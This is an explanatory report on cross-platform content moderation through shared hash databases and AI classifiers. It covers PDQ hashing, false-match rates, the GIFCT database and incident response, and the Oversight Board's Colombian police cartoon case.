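# Shared hash databases, AI classifiers and coordinated moderation across platforms: how errors and political pressure spread, and which safeguards exist

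## How shared lists and AI classifiers work together

Many of the images and videos that online platforms remove for breaking the law or the platforms' own rules are old. The same abuse photograph or propaganda clip keeps reappearing for years, on the same service and on others. To recognise such a file without reviewing it again, companies compute a hash, a short string of data that identifies the file but does not contain it. They add these hashes to a shared list, a database against which each company checks its own content. The best-known lists cover child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and terrorist propaganda; an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), runs the list for terrorist propaganda. Some schemes also share other signals, meaning any information that one company passes on to help another detect a violation, such as web addresses, keywords or, in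 the Lantern programme against child sexual exploitation, account details.

Platforms can use a shared list to find only material that somebody has already added to it. To find new material, they use classifiers, AI models that estimate from the content itself whether it breaks a rule. The two techniques increasingly overlap, since platforms can use classifiers to find candidates for a list and train classifiers on material already listed.

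Companies share lists because offenders use more than one site. *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content* (Stockwell, Wake and colleagues, 2025), a report for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, describes offenders who post the same material to several sites from the start, or who move to another site after a removal. Sharing can also reduce how often people have to view these images. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test of two hashing algorithms by researchers at the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, points out that each failure to recognise a known image forces another person to look at it. It conservatively estimates that this happens hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian law enforcement alone. Sharing also lets a small company with few moderators use decisions that a large one has already made.

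### One image on two platforms

Suppose a user posts a picture of masked men with a flag on platform A. A's classifier gives it a high score, and a moderator decides that it is an armed group's propaganda and removes it. A then computes hashes of the file and uploads them to a shared list, with labels for the type of content, the group behind it and the behaviour it shows. A does not share the picture itself or the name of the person who posted it. GIFCT states that its own list involves no user data.

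A week later somebody else posts a smaller, recompressed copy on platform B. B computes the copy's hash, finds A's entry close by and has to decide for itself what to do. In *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, Thorley (2023), writing as GIFCT's director of technology, explains that a match flags content for a member to review under its own policies, and that members use the hashes in different ways. Some steps may involve no person. Stockwell and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which an automated filter checks each submission against known copies, banned keywords and the platform's rules. The platform publishes what passes. It deletes, blocks, blurs or down-ranks the rest, and may suspend or report the account, depending on the system's confidence score and the severity of the violation. The user can appeal, a human moderator may review the decision, and the result can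 go back into the automated system as a correction.

If the user on B appeals and wins because the picture is a press photograph that A's moderator misread, B restores the post. B can also record its disagreement with the label if the list allows it, as GIFCT's does. Other members can see that disagreement, but it does not restore the copies that platforms C and D have already removed, and they may remove more while the entry remains on the shared list.

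### Exact and approximate hashes

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, matches only exact copies of a file. Changing one pixel or saving a JPEG as a PNG produces a completely different hash. Accidental false matches practically never happen, but the hash also almost always misses copies that an app has recompressed. Dalins and colleagues write that files in police work pick up watermarks and new formats as people share them, sometimes because an offender wants to avoid detection and sometimes because the service converts them.

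A perceptual hash stays similar when a picture is resized, recompressed or slightly edited, because it is computed from how the picture looks. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the long-established perceptual hash for detecting CSAM. Because Microsoft controls access to it, much of the public testing covers other algorithms, including PDQ, which Facebook released for anyone to use (*Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, 2019).

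Cole (2026), in *Similarity at scale*, describes how PDQ turns a picture into a 256-bit hash. The program shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels, discards the colour, blurs the picture and reduces it to a 64 by 64 grid of brightness values. A discrete cosine transform then rewrites that grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine detail. The program keeps a 16 by 16 block of numbers, each measuring how strongly one of the coarse patterns appears in the picture. Every number above the median becomes a 1 in the hash, and every other number becomes a 0.

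The program compares two hashes by counting the positions at which they differ, which is called the Hamming distance. Identical hashes have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones should differ at about 128 of the 256 positions. In Cole's illustration, JPEG compression changes 2 bits of the hash, shrinking the image changes 10, adding noise changes 14 and a ten-pixel crop changes 18. The hash of a picture with a different structure differs by 120 bits.

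The match threshold is the largest distance between two hashes that still counts as the same content. PDQ's documentation, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, recommends a threshold of 31. It also recommends discarding any hash with a quality score of 49 or less, because a nearly uniform picture has too few features to identify it.

Dalins and colleagues tested the algorithm on 225,887 images that police had classified as child exploitation material in ten investigations. When they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96% of the copies stayed within a distance of 30. The cut at the median gives good-quality hashes equal numbers of 1s and 0s, so the distances between them are even, and a threshold of 30 is in practice the same as one of 31. Adding a large opaque logo in the corner, however, pushed just over half the copies beyond that distance. Cropping away less than 5% of an image or rotating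 it by more than about five degrees could also prevent a match. Anyone who wants to catch such copies will be tempted to raise the threshold.

### How often unrelated images match

If hashes were strings of coin tosses, the chance that two of them differ in at most 31 of 256 places would be

P = [C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 31)] / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻³⁸,

or about 10⁻³⁷, where C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose k differing positions. A platform that checked a billion uploads a day against a list of a million hashes would make 10¹⁵ comparisons daily, and could expect one coincidence in roughly 10²² days.

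PDQ encodes the coarse layout of a photograph, and many photographs have similar layouts, with the sky at the top, a face in the middle or a white background behind a product. The bits in a PDQ hash are therefore not random. Dalins and colleagues found in their own data that certain bits tended towards 1 or 0 within one genre of picture, as would be expected for passport photographs, which show a head and shoulders against a flat background.

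*Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2023) compares about 50 million random pairs from a million Flickr photographs. On average, the PDQ hashes of two photographs differed in half their bits, with a standard deviation of 0.0321 of the hash length, close to the ideal of 0.0313 for random bits. If the bits were random, the nearest of 50 million pairs should still differ in roughly 84 bits, but the nearest pair in the data differed in 10. That pair may well be two shots of the same scene, since the researchers had removed only byte-for-byte duplicates, and in that case a match would hardly count as an error.

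Shared elements had a clearer effect. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same watermark on every picture, the closest of 12.5 million pairs differed by 52 bits. With the same black border, the closest pair differed by 54. When they only recompressed, cropped, mirrored or resized the pictures, the closest pairs differed by 64 to 76 bits. All of these distances are well above the recommended threshold of 31. So accidental matches between ordinary photographs are far more likely than 10⁻³⁷, but they still seem to be rare at that threshold.

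Some kinds of picture are more prone to false matches than average. *MONET* (2026) describes a large image collection for training image generators, whose builders used pHash, the 64-bit algorithm that inspired PDQ, to remove duplicates. It reports that a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug ended up in one group, with hashes a single bit apart, because each was a small object on a plain background. PDQ works in the same way, though its longer hash and its quality score guard against much of this. Hashing compares images rather than the things they depict, so very similar pictures of different items can match, as the British regulator Ofcom notes in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology*. Deliberate collisions are a separate problem from these accidental ones, and researchers have produced them for the algorithm behind Apple's abandoned plan to match photos on phones.

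Two companies that use the same list can have very different error rates if they set different matching thresholds. McKeown (2025) writes in *Beyond Hamming Distance* that any threshold trades false matches against misses when the distances between altered copies overlap with those between unrelated images. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) reports experiments that set PDQ's threshold at 0.325 of the hash, about 83 bits, to catch more altered copies. At that setting, the system flagged 1% of harmless images.

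### Classifiers and the base rate

A classifier can catch a newly made image that is not yet on any list, because it does not need a listed item to compare against. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that receives an instruction, the text of a policy and a piece of content, and returns a probability that the content violates the policy. The operator calibrates a cut-off on test examples, and content that scores above it counts as a violation.

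The models are also improving. General-purpose models that handle both text and images outperform the moderation systems platforms now use, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). *UNIVID* (2026) describes a model of this type on a live video platform, where the new system cut missed violations by 42.7% and wrongful enforcement by 37.0% compared with the previous one.

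If violations are rare enough, even a good classifier's flags can be mostly wrong. Suppose 100 out of ten million uploads break the rule, and a classifier catches all 100 but also flags 0.1% of the harmless uploads. It would wrongly flag about 10,000 uploads, so about 99% of its flags would be mistakes.

In symbols, if a share p of uploads violates the rule, the classifier catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of flags that are correct is

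ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Since s is already 1, only a lower f or a higher p can increase the share of flags that are correct. If f falls to 1 in 100,000, half the flags are correct. If f stays the same but the system scans only a group in which 1 upload in 100 is a violation, 91% of the flags are correct. This is why Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, on the European Union's proposed scanning rules, separates the question of who is scanned, which determines the base rate, from what the system looks for. The article lists better models, higher thresholds and more review among the remedies for false positives. The number of messages scanned also adds to reviewers' work. Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) calculates that an error rate of 0.01% over a billion messages produces 100,000 extra alerts for people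 to check. It also warns that error rates rise as scanning moves from known abuse material to unknown material and then to conversations that might be grooming.

How far this argument applies is disputed. Muffett's *it is simply not feasible to perform detection of known and new* reproduces a September 2025 open letter in which scientists argue that no filter can detect known and new CSAM across hundreds of millions of users with acceptable accuracy. In *EU academic letter response*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection answers a similar academic letter by objecting that people once said the same of PhotoDNA, and that years of use have not produced the predicted flood of false positives.

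The Canadian Centre has the stronger argument about accidental matches when systems look for known images at a strict threshold, since the published measurements of PDQ give no reason to expect large numbers of them. But PhotoDNA's record is evidence only about matching. It doesn't show how accurate a classifier that looks for new material would be, and an error rate of one in a thousand in such a classifier would be enough to produce the result above. The evidence on PhotoDNA is also hard for outsiders to check. McKeown and Buchanan left it out of their tests because it is a controlled technology and not readily available.

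### Where AI enters

AI can affect a list-based system at four points: what goes on the list, what counts as a match, what action follows, and what other models learn from the entries. It does so at all four in a TikTok system that Liang, Wang and colleagues describe in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025). They built it to stop harmful trends that spread faster than the company could retrain a classifier. TikTok doesn't share the list with other companies, but the design doesn't require it to be kept in-house.

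The system's "seed" videos work like entries on a shared list. Some come from human moderators, some from an algorithm that picks representatives from dense clusters of similar videos, and some from a check on which seeds have recently found the right material. Similarly, an entry on a shared list can begin as a classifier's flag, which can make the base-rate problem worse. If a platform hashed all 10,100 flagged items in the example and uploaded the hashes without review, about 10,000 of the new entries would be mistakes, and other companies would then accurately match copies of the wrongly flagged content.

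Liang and colleagues also replace the perceptual hash with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to each video so that similar videos get similar numbers. They trained the network on 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed labels. It learned to assign similar numbers to videos with the same risk label, even if they look different, and different numbers to lookalikes with different labels. The system can therefore match far more than slightly edited copies of the same picture. In three live trends that the team checked by hand, it found over 95% of the videos, while the existing classifier found under 3%. Staff could respond to a new trend within a day instead of the usual five.

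Broader matching also brings in more unrelated items. In offline tests, about 84% of the 200 top-ranked candidates belonged to the trend in question. This measures ranking and gives little information about error rates at the cut-off for automatic action, but it shows that items close together in an embedding can be unrelated. *MONET*, which used a different embedding to find copies of images, found that images with the same layout but different content could pass as duplicates. Two bar charts from the same template, with entirely different data, had a similarity score of 0.92, and two quotation cards with the same portrait and different words scored 0.91, both well above the 0.75 cut-off for a duplicate. With an embedding of that sort, a moderation system could treat an extremist slogan and a rebuttal in the same layout as the same item.

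TikTok also uses the similarity score to choose the action. Different thresholds trigger different responses, from flagging a video for review to restricting it, on the assumption that closeness to a seed measures risk. When the company switched the system on, the total number of actions rose by 10.32%, with no significant change in its other key metrics. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign of effectiveness, and the hand-checked trends support them. The increase alone doesn't establish effectiveness, because mistaken actions would also raise the total.

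The last entry point is the way these systems learn from feedback and past labels. TikTok uses a feedback loop that measures how accurate the retrieved videos are and adjusts the seeds and thresholds, which can correct errors quickly when the feedback is sound. But past labels also shaped the embedding model. If a company trains a classifier on the contents of a shared list, the model also learns from the wrong entries, and it may flag new pictures like them even after their hashes are deleted.

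### Three kinds of fault

The press photograph on platform A was a mistaken entry, an item on a shared list that does not meet the list's criteria. Every later match against it is technically correct, so a stricter matching threshold doesn't help. Somebody has to correct the list, and each platform has to undo the actions it took because of the entry. A classifier's wrong flag also becomes a mistaken entry once a company adds the item to the shared list.

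In a false match, the entry is correct, but the system matches innocent content to it, as with the bee and the coffee mug. The remedy is to change the algorithm or the threshold, because deleting the entry would only allow the real item to be shared again.

The remaining fault is a correct match in an innocent context. The file belongs on the list, but the person who posted it was reporting the news, documenting a crime or condemning the group that made it. Better hashing cannot fix this, because a hash carries no information about the caption, the account or the purpose. A related problem arises even with CSAM, where removal is right whatever the motive. EDRi (2023), a European network of digital rights groups, cites a sample of 150 accounts that had been reported to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. Meta estimated that 75% of them had shared the material without intending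 to harm a child, for instance out of outrage or as a bad joke. The sample is small and the estimate is Meta's own, but it shows how little a correct match can establish about the person behind the account. This matters when the next step is a suspension or a report to the police.

A user whose post disappears, perhaps with a line about community rules, can't tell whether the cause was a false match, a missed innocent context, or a mistaken entry in the shared list. A careful moderator on that platform can correct the first two. If the entry is mistaken, the moderator can restore the post, but other platforms that use the list may still remove it.

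## The GIFCT database of terrorist content

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017 as a consortium, and it later became a non-profit organisation with its own staff. The staff now manage the hash database, and GIFCT (2022) reported that the handover to them was complete. The member companies still make most decisions about individual entries, including what to add, how to label it and when to remove it.

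### Who can add a hash, and what a match triggers

To use the database, a company has to join GIFCT and sign an information-sharing agreement. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) names 23 companies and services that had connected to the database or were connecting, among them Facebook, YouTube, Discord, Dropbox and Zoom. GIFCT had 39 members at the time, so a platform can belong to GIFCT without checking its uploads against the database. GIFCT's own staff can also create hashes, although a year earlier GIFCT had described access as open to member companies only. Researchers, governments and the people whose posts match an entry have no access.

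An entry has to fit GIFCT's taxonomy, a set of written criteria that began with groups on a United Nations sanctions list and has since widened. The criteria concern who produced the content and what kind of terrorist behaviour it shows. The press photograph of masked men with a flag doesn't belong in the database, because a news photographer took it. If the armed group had released the same picture as propaganda, it could belong there, and a journalist's repost would then be a correct match.

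An entry's labels can name a group on the sanctions list, describe the behaviour (such as recruitment or a threat) or link the content to a particular attack.

GIFCT says that adding a hash triggers no direct or automatic action on another member's platform. But it also says it does not dictate how members use the hashes or enforce their own rules, so a member could presumably delete every match without reviewing it.

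Small companies have the strongest reason to skip human review. The Global Network Initiative, which works on free expression and privacy, convened a discussion about shared lists. Its summary, *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), notes that such systems often leave little room for human review and that smaller platforms have less capacity to check the material behind a shared signal. GIFCT's annual figures for the database cover only entries, not matches, removals or successful appeals, so outsiders can't tell how often members skip the review.

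### What is on the list

GIFCT's last two annual reports describe the database as follows.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | about 2.3 million | about 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | about 408,000 | about 408,000 |
| Distinct images | 330,000 | 329,000 |
| Distinct videos | 78,000 | 79,000 |
| Distinct texts (PDFs) | 200 | 200 |
| Hashes with a behavioural label | 91% | 92% |
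| Of these: glorification of terrorist acts | 75.94% | 75.62% |
| Of these: graphic violence | 16.65% | 16.02% |
| Of these: recruitment and instruction | 5.27% | 6.29% |
| Of these: imminent credible threats | 2.14% | 2.07% |
| Hashes with any member feedback | about 2% | about 2% |

The database holds about six hashes for every distinct item. Some of the extra hashes come from edited copies, and others probably come from members running several algorithms on the same file, since the database accepts both cryptographic and perceptual hashes. In 2025 the number of hashes rose by about 123,500 while the number of distinct items stayed the same. Most of the new hashes were probably for further versions of content already in the database, although members may also have removed about as many items as they added. In 2024 members added 38,000 distinct items, but the total number of hashes fell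 slightly because they also removed entries they no longer needed.

The percentages for each behaviour apply only to hashes that have a behavioural label. Glorification therefore accounts for about 70% of the whole database, or some 1.7 million hashes. This category also leaves the most to a moderator's judgement. Whether a portrait of a dead commander glorifies terrorism depends on who made it and why, while a video of a killing is graphic whoever posts it. GIFCT gives no breakdown by group, language or region, so outsiders can't see whose propaganda the database mostly covers. GIFCT says it wants to address a bias towards Islamist extremism in the wider counterterrorism field.

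About 13% of the hashes carry a label for a specific attack, and four attacks account for 95% of those. The largest group, with 119,764 hashes or about 5% of the database, relates to a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, which the attackers filmed. The 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, accounts for another 90,772. GIFCT explains in its report for 2024 that users keep uploading altered versions of the footage to get past detection, and that members keep hashing them. These figures are a good argument for sharing, since without a common list each platform would have to find tens of thousands of versions of the same footage itself.

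### Feedback and removal

Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but they rarely do. About 2% of hashes, roughly 48,000, have any such feedback, and more than 2.3 million have none.

Nearly all of the feedback expresses agreement, but this is limited evidence of accuracy because members choose which entries to comment on. A moderator who disagrees with an entry can leave the post up without giving feedback. A small random sample would be more informative. Suppose reviewers checked the original content of 1,000 distinct items drawn at random and found 20 that did not meet the criteria. They could estimate, with 95% confidence, that between 1.3% and 3.1% of all items were mistaken, or roughly 5,000 to 13,000 of the 408,000. GIFCT's chapters on the database report no test of this kind.

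GIFCT lists four reasons why a member might remove a hash:

- The member reviews its own past submissions and finds one that doesn't fit the taxonomy.
- Another member's feedback prompts a review.
- Terrorist groups have changed how they use the content, or new information has come to light.
- The member no longer has the original file.

In each case a company decides whether to act. GIFCT mentions no number of objections that would suspend an entry and no deadline for answering an objection. It also doesn't describe a way for users to challenge an entry, though its membership criteria require every company to handle appeals from its own users. A successful appeal on platform B would correct the list only if B recorded its disagreement and platform A, which had added the hash, then looked at the comment and agreed to delete the hash.

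This arrangement also depends on the contributor staying in GIFCT. X, formerly Twitter, was one of the connected companies at the end of 2024 and left GIFCT during 2025 to concentrate on its own trust and safety work. GIFCT reported the departure without saying who now maintains any hashes that X contributed.

The last reason for removal matters most for quality control. Each company keeps removed content for a limited period, under its own policy and applicable privacy laws, and then deletes the file. It may delete the hash too, but GIFCT doesn't require it to. A hash can therefore stay on the list and keep producing matches after the only company known to have held the content can no longer check it.

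### What an outside auditor could check

Without any original files, an auditor with full access to the database could count the entries that lack labels, look for near-identical hashes with contradictory labels and read the recorded disagreements. In the most revealing test, the auditor would hash files already in hand, such as well-known press photographs or videos that human rights groups have collected as evidence, and compare the results with the database. Any match would point to a possible mistaken entry, or to genuine propaganda that journalists and investigators also need to use.

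Finding the content behind an entry is much harder. Nobody can turn a hash back into a picture, and GIFCT states that it does not own or store any source data, so the auditor would have to ask the company that contributed the hash. If the company had deleted the file, the auditor would have to look for a copy elsewhere, and a cryptographic hash would require an exact copy.

This would also distort any random sample. The auditor could judge only the entries whose files still exist, and these would tend to be recent or to come from companies with long retention periods. The oldest entries, whose context has had the most time to change, would be the hardest to assess. Even a perfect audit of the entries would not show how matches affected users, because each platform holds its own records of what it did after a match.

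GIFCT has reasons not to keep the files, since a central store would be a large archive of propaganda and murder videos, attractive to thieves and difficult to reconcile with the deletion rules its members follow. Entries could instead be checked early, while somebody still has the content. Tech Against Terrorism, which used to help prepare applicants for GIFCT membership, runs a separate hash database of terrorist material and verifies the content itself. It calls verification crucial because context often determines whether the material breaks a law or a platform's policy. GIFCT could get some of the same benefit by having a second member review a random share of new entries before the first member's retention period ends.

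Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion also wanted operators to build in ways to audit shared lists and to explain in their transparency reports how they handle errors. One argued that not using such lists at all probably poses greater human rights risks than using them, above all for protecting children and preventing violence.

### How far AI finds or labels the entries

GIFCT doesn't disclose how many entries began as a classifier's flag, or how many labels a model assigned. In *A View from the CT Foxhole*, a 2026 interview by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, GIFCT's executive director Naureen Chowdhury Fink says that many members use AI to find harmful content. She doesn't say how much of that content ends up in the shared database, or whether a person reviews it first. Automation also plays some part in removing entries, since GIFCT's 2024 report mentions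 both automated and human reviews of the hashes members submitted.

The labels GIFCT describes do not record how a member found an item, so an entry that two moderators examined looks the same as one that a company uploaded straight from a classifier. When violations are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong, and other members would have no warning. If each entry stated whether a person had confirmed it, a cautious platform could send unconfirmed matches to its moderators and act faster on the rest.

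Fink says terrorist groups use generative AI to alter their material so that moderation systems miss it. If an AI tool can make hundreds of altered versions of a video in minutes, members will need to hash more copies or match more loosely, and they will have less time to look at each copy.

### The START review

In 2024 GIFCT set up a working group to review the database. Researchers from START, whose full name is the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism, led the group. The researchers held sessions with member platforms and with experts from six government and civil society organisations, and wrote a report on the state of the database, how members used it, and how well it and its taxonomy worked. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, this produced concrete recommendations for making the database more transparent and accurate, which GIFCT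 would implement throughout 2025.

The group found barriers that kept members from commenting on hashes through the feedback system and from using other database functions. In response, GIFCT committed to addressing these barriers and identifying metrics for progress.

The most visible result is a member portal called Compass. Gilmour (2026), in *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*, writes that GIFCT based it partly on findings from the working group and from a 2025 group for investigators at member companies. Compass gives moderators intelligence bulletins, guidebooks and research, which may help them judge a match but don't correct entries in the database. At the end of 2025, the share of hashes with feedback was still about 2%. GIFCT's chapter on the database for that year doesn't mention the START review or list the recommendations GIFCT had carried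 out.

GIFCT plans to put more weight on new kinds of signal in 2026. *GIFCT's 2025 Working Groups Deliver Multistakeholder Outputs Progressing Safety Efforts Online* (Charley G., 2026) announces a group on audio analysis, the sharing of web addresses and the paths users take across platforms, with the aim of "moving beyond hashing". Gilmour reports that the investigators had asked for more such sharing, with guardrails and advice from human rights specialists. They had good reason, because extremists spread their activity over several services and each company sees only part of it. But the new signals may be harder to check than hashes, and GIFCT is preparing to add them before it has shown that members check the hashes.

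START also had earlier ties to GIFCT. START has reported that its researcher Braniff sat on GIFCT's advisory committee and co-wrote a paper for GIFCT's 2021 review of the taxonomy, to which another START researcher contributed. Because of these ties, the reviewers knew the subject well, but START wasn't a complete outsider.

### An activation in October 2026

GIFCT also runs an Incident Response Framework, a set of procedures for sharing information after an attack. Its members created the framework after the Christchurch gunman streamed his attack live. GIFCT (2025) announced a revised version in September 2025, following a separate outside review. As GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* explains, there are now three types of activation:

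- A Perpetrator Content Incident deals with images or video of an attack that the attacker or an accomplice produced.
- A Digital Footprint Incident applies when the attacker had a significant online presence but made no such recording.
- An Incident Advisory covers unclear or open-ended situations.

Members can add hashes under a label for an attack only in a Perpetrator Content Incident, which requires a formal decision by GIFCT's Operating Board. The board consists of technology companies.

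GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Kuching* (2026) describes GIFCT's response to an attack in Malaysia. GIFCT and its members were already exchanging information about the violence when GIFCT activated a Perpetrator Content Incident at 8:46 a.m. US Eastern time on October 21, 2026, which allowed members to share hashes of the attacker's videos and images. GIFCT alerted all its members, the Malaysian government and its advisory committee, and published a notice at 9:15. Meanwhile, each platform searched for the content and reviewed what it found under its own rules, including copies posted "in a range of contexts".

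GIFCT ended the activation at 3:54 p.m. the next day, after about 31 hours. It based the decision on the time since the attack and on members' reports of how often people were still trying to upload new versions. By then members had added about 826 visually distinct items. They could keep adding hashes afterwards, and GIFCT planned a debriefing with members and outside groups.

The volume varies greatly between attacks. GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Rome* (2026) reports that members added only about 42 distinct items during a 23-hour activation a month earlier. GIFCT did not publish how many uploads matched the new hashes in either case, or how many of them were news reports. A shared list is most useful during an attack, because copies spread within minutes. But moderators also have the least time then to separate the attacker's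 footage from a bystander's, which a Perpetrator Content Incident does not cover.

These activations have become much more common.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of any type | 7 | 14 | 28 (to November 10) |
| Activations that opened the database to footage of the attack | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| GIFCT members | 33 (end of year) | 39 (end of year) | 44 (November) |

The counts for 2025 and 2026 come from GIFCT's running list, *Incident Response Activity*. For 2024, this list includes only five of the seven activations in GIFCT's annual report. The events in Mumbai and Aleppo are missing.

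Part of the increase may come from the new framework, which GIFCT designed to cover a broader range of harms. GIFCT recorded six activations in 2025 before September and eight from September onwards. But the new framework can't easily explain why activations that opened the database rose from two to ten, because the earlier framework also had procedures for footage produced by attackers. Attackers seem to be producing more of this material, or GIFCT has become quicker to respond to it.

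Membership has grown too. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists seven new members for that year: Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype. GIFCT (2026) put the total at 44 in November 2026. None of the seven new members was on GIFCT's list of services connected or connecting to the database at the end of 2025. That list was the same as the year before, except that X was no longer on it.

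## The Colombian police cartoon: one mistaken entry, many removals

GIFCT publishes no figures on successful appeals, so its reports can't show what effect a mistaken entry has. The best public record of such an error comes from a single company, Meta, which checks posts on Facebook and Instagram against its own collections of hashes, called Media Matching Service banks. In September 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to hear appeals against its moderation decisions, ruled on a cartoon that Meta had added to one of these banks by mistake. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations.

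### A drawing in the bank for criminal organisations

According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a Facebook user in Colombia posted the cartoon in September 2020 as a comment on someone else's post, during nationwide protests that followed a police killing. The drawing imitates the National Police crest. Three officers hold batons over their heads and seem to be kicking and beating a person who lies bleeding beside a book and a pencil. The caption names the force and adds the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

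Meta removed the comment in January 2022, 16 months later, because it matched an image in a bank for criminal organisations. Three people had viewed the comment and nobody had reported it. Meta can set a bank to check only new uploads or to search existing posts as well, so a new entry can lead to the removal of posts that are years old. The Board doesn't say when the image was added to the bank, but a search of existing posts would explain the gap.

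The user appealed. Meta kept the comment down but changed the policy it cited from dangerous individuals and organisations to violence and incitement. Meta decided that the cartoon broke neither policy only after the Board had selected the case. It restored the comment about a month after removing it.

This was a mistaken entry rather than a false match, so every post with the same cartoon was at risk.

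### Why Meta's checks failed

Meta told the Board that a human reviewer had added the cartoon by mistake. Two reviewers have to agree before an image goes into a bank for this policy. The Board's decision doesn't explain how the cartoon passed that check.

Requiring two reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of harmless images, and they erred independently, both would be wrong about 0.25% of them, or 1 in 400. If the second reviewer always made the same mistakes as the first, the error rate would stay at 5%. Two people applying the same guidelines to a drawing of uniforms, batons and blood could easily misread it in the same way.

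The appeal should have been another chance to catch the error. In a public comment on the case, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American digital rights group, warned that moderators may judge a post more harshly if they know it matched a bank of forbidden content. Reviewers can receive guidance from Meta's banks about a matching post, but the Board doesn't say whether the person who handled this appeal saw any.

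The reviewer on appeal kept the comment down, but for a different reason from the one that had put the cartoon in the bank. This suggests that the entry was wrong. A simple count of appeals would hide that evidence, because it would treat the result as support for the removal.

Of the 215 users who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 (98%) won. Meta's automatic system for spotting entries with many successful appeals alerted an engineering team around the time of the removal. A month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case, Meta still had not reviewed the entry or taken it out of the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for judging the content. Meta also did not say when it would have dealt with the alert.

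### The total that Meta withheld

After the Board selected the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals of the cartoon and the resulting strikes and account restrictions. It took a long time to verify how many posts it had removed, then barred the Board from publishing the number, saying it would not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems.

Without the total number of removals, nobody outside Meta can tell what share of the affected users appealed. If 20% did, Meta removed 1,075 copies. If 2% did, it removed 10,750, and more than 10,000 people lost a post without appealing. The total would show how much damage this entry did, though Meta is right that one bad entry is little evidence of how accurate a whole system is.

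A technical fault can do more damage than a mistaken entry. Meta said in its enforcement report for early 2022 that it had restored more than 413,000 pieces of content after a bug in its matching technology, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology.

The Center also asked whether the Colombian government had any part in the cartoon's removal, since Colombian authorities had asked platforms to take down material linked to dissident groups. The Board's decision mentions no government request. The case therefore isn't evidence of political capture, though a deliberate entry would have spread the same way.

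### What the Board asked for and what Meta did

The Board made three recommendations and set a test for each. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* gives the company's responses, and its *Oversight Board recommendations* table, last updated in June 2026, lists the status of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | The Board's test | Meta's answer in 2022 | Status in June 2026 |
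|---|---|---|---|
| Reassess entries that attract many appeals and many successful ones | Meta tells the Board what rates trigger a review, and confirms publicly that all its banks of violating content have such a mechanism | Implement in part | Complete |
| Limit the time between flagging an entry and removing it | Meta tells the Board its target time and provides data on its progress over a year | Implement in part | In progress |
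| Publish error rates for mistaken entries, broken down by policy | The figures appear in Meta's regular enforcement report | Declined | No further action |

Meta also uses "complete" for partial implementation, as long as it has done what it promised in its own response, so the word doesn't necessarily mean that Meta passed the Board's test.

After reassessing, Meta said in 2022 that most of its banks already had automatic alerts for unusual numbers of appeals. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a cluster of content after a few successful appeals if the ratio of successful to failed appeals is high enough. Staff then review the content and, if it is harmless, can move it to an "ignore" bank, which stops Meta's systems from removing it in future. Meta did not publish the thresholds for the pause. Meta (2023) reported in February that some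 teams had begun small-scale tests of better ways to remove mistaken entries.

Meta was slower to set deadlines. It wrote in 2022 that for some established banks, staff pulled entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours for another review, and that time limits would probably continue to differ between banks. In its report for the second half of 2024, Meta described a new system that detects when an entry is matching a large volume of harmless content. The system pauses further action on the entry, and staff are expected to review it within 36 hours.

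A year later Meta added a rule that permanently stops enforcement against an entry if nobody completes the review in time. Without this rule in 2022, removals of the cartoon could continue for as long as nobody dealt with the alert.

With this change, Meta declared the recommendation on deadlines complete, although its June 2026 table still lists it as in progress. The table is probably out of date, because it also lists a recommendation on overturn rates as unfinished, even though Meta had closed that one in the same report. Meta gave the Board the full guidance in confidence, so outsiders have only a summary, which includes no data on how quickly staff review entries in practice.

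The published descriptions also don't make clear what triggers a pause. In 2024 Meta referred to large numbers of harmless matches, but in its later report it referred only to a high volume of matches. After a filmed attack, a correct entry can match thousands of uploads within hours. If volume alone triggered a pause, Meta would stop removing the footage when people were spreading it fastest. The summary mentions no exception for such events.

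It is also unclear what happens to posts that Meta has already removed. In 2024 the company was still working on guidance for restoring them, and its later update describes only how enforcement stops. The Board had asked Meta to measure how long it took to put harmless content back online.

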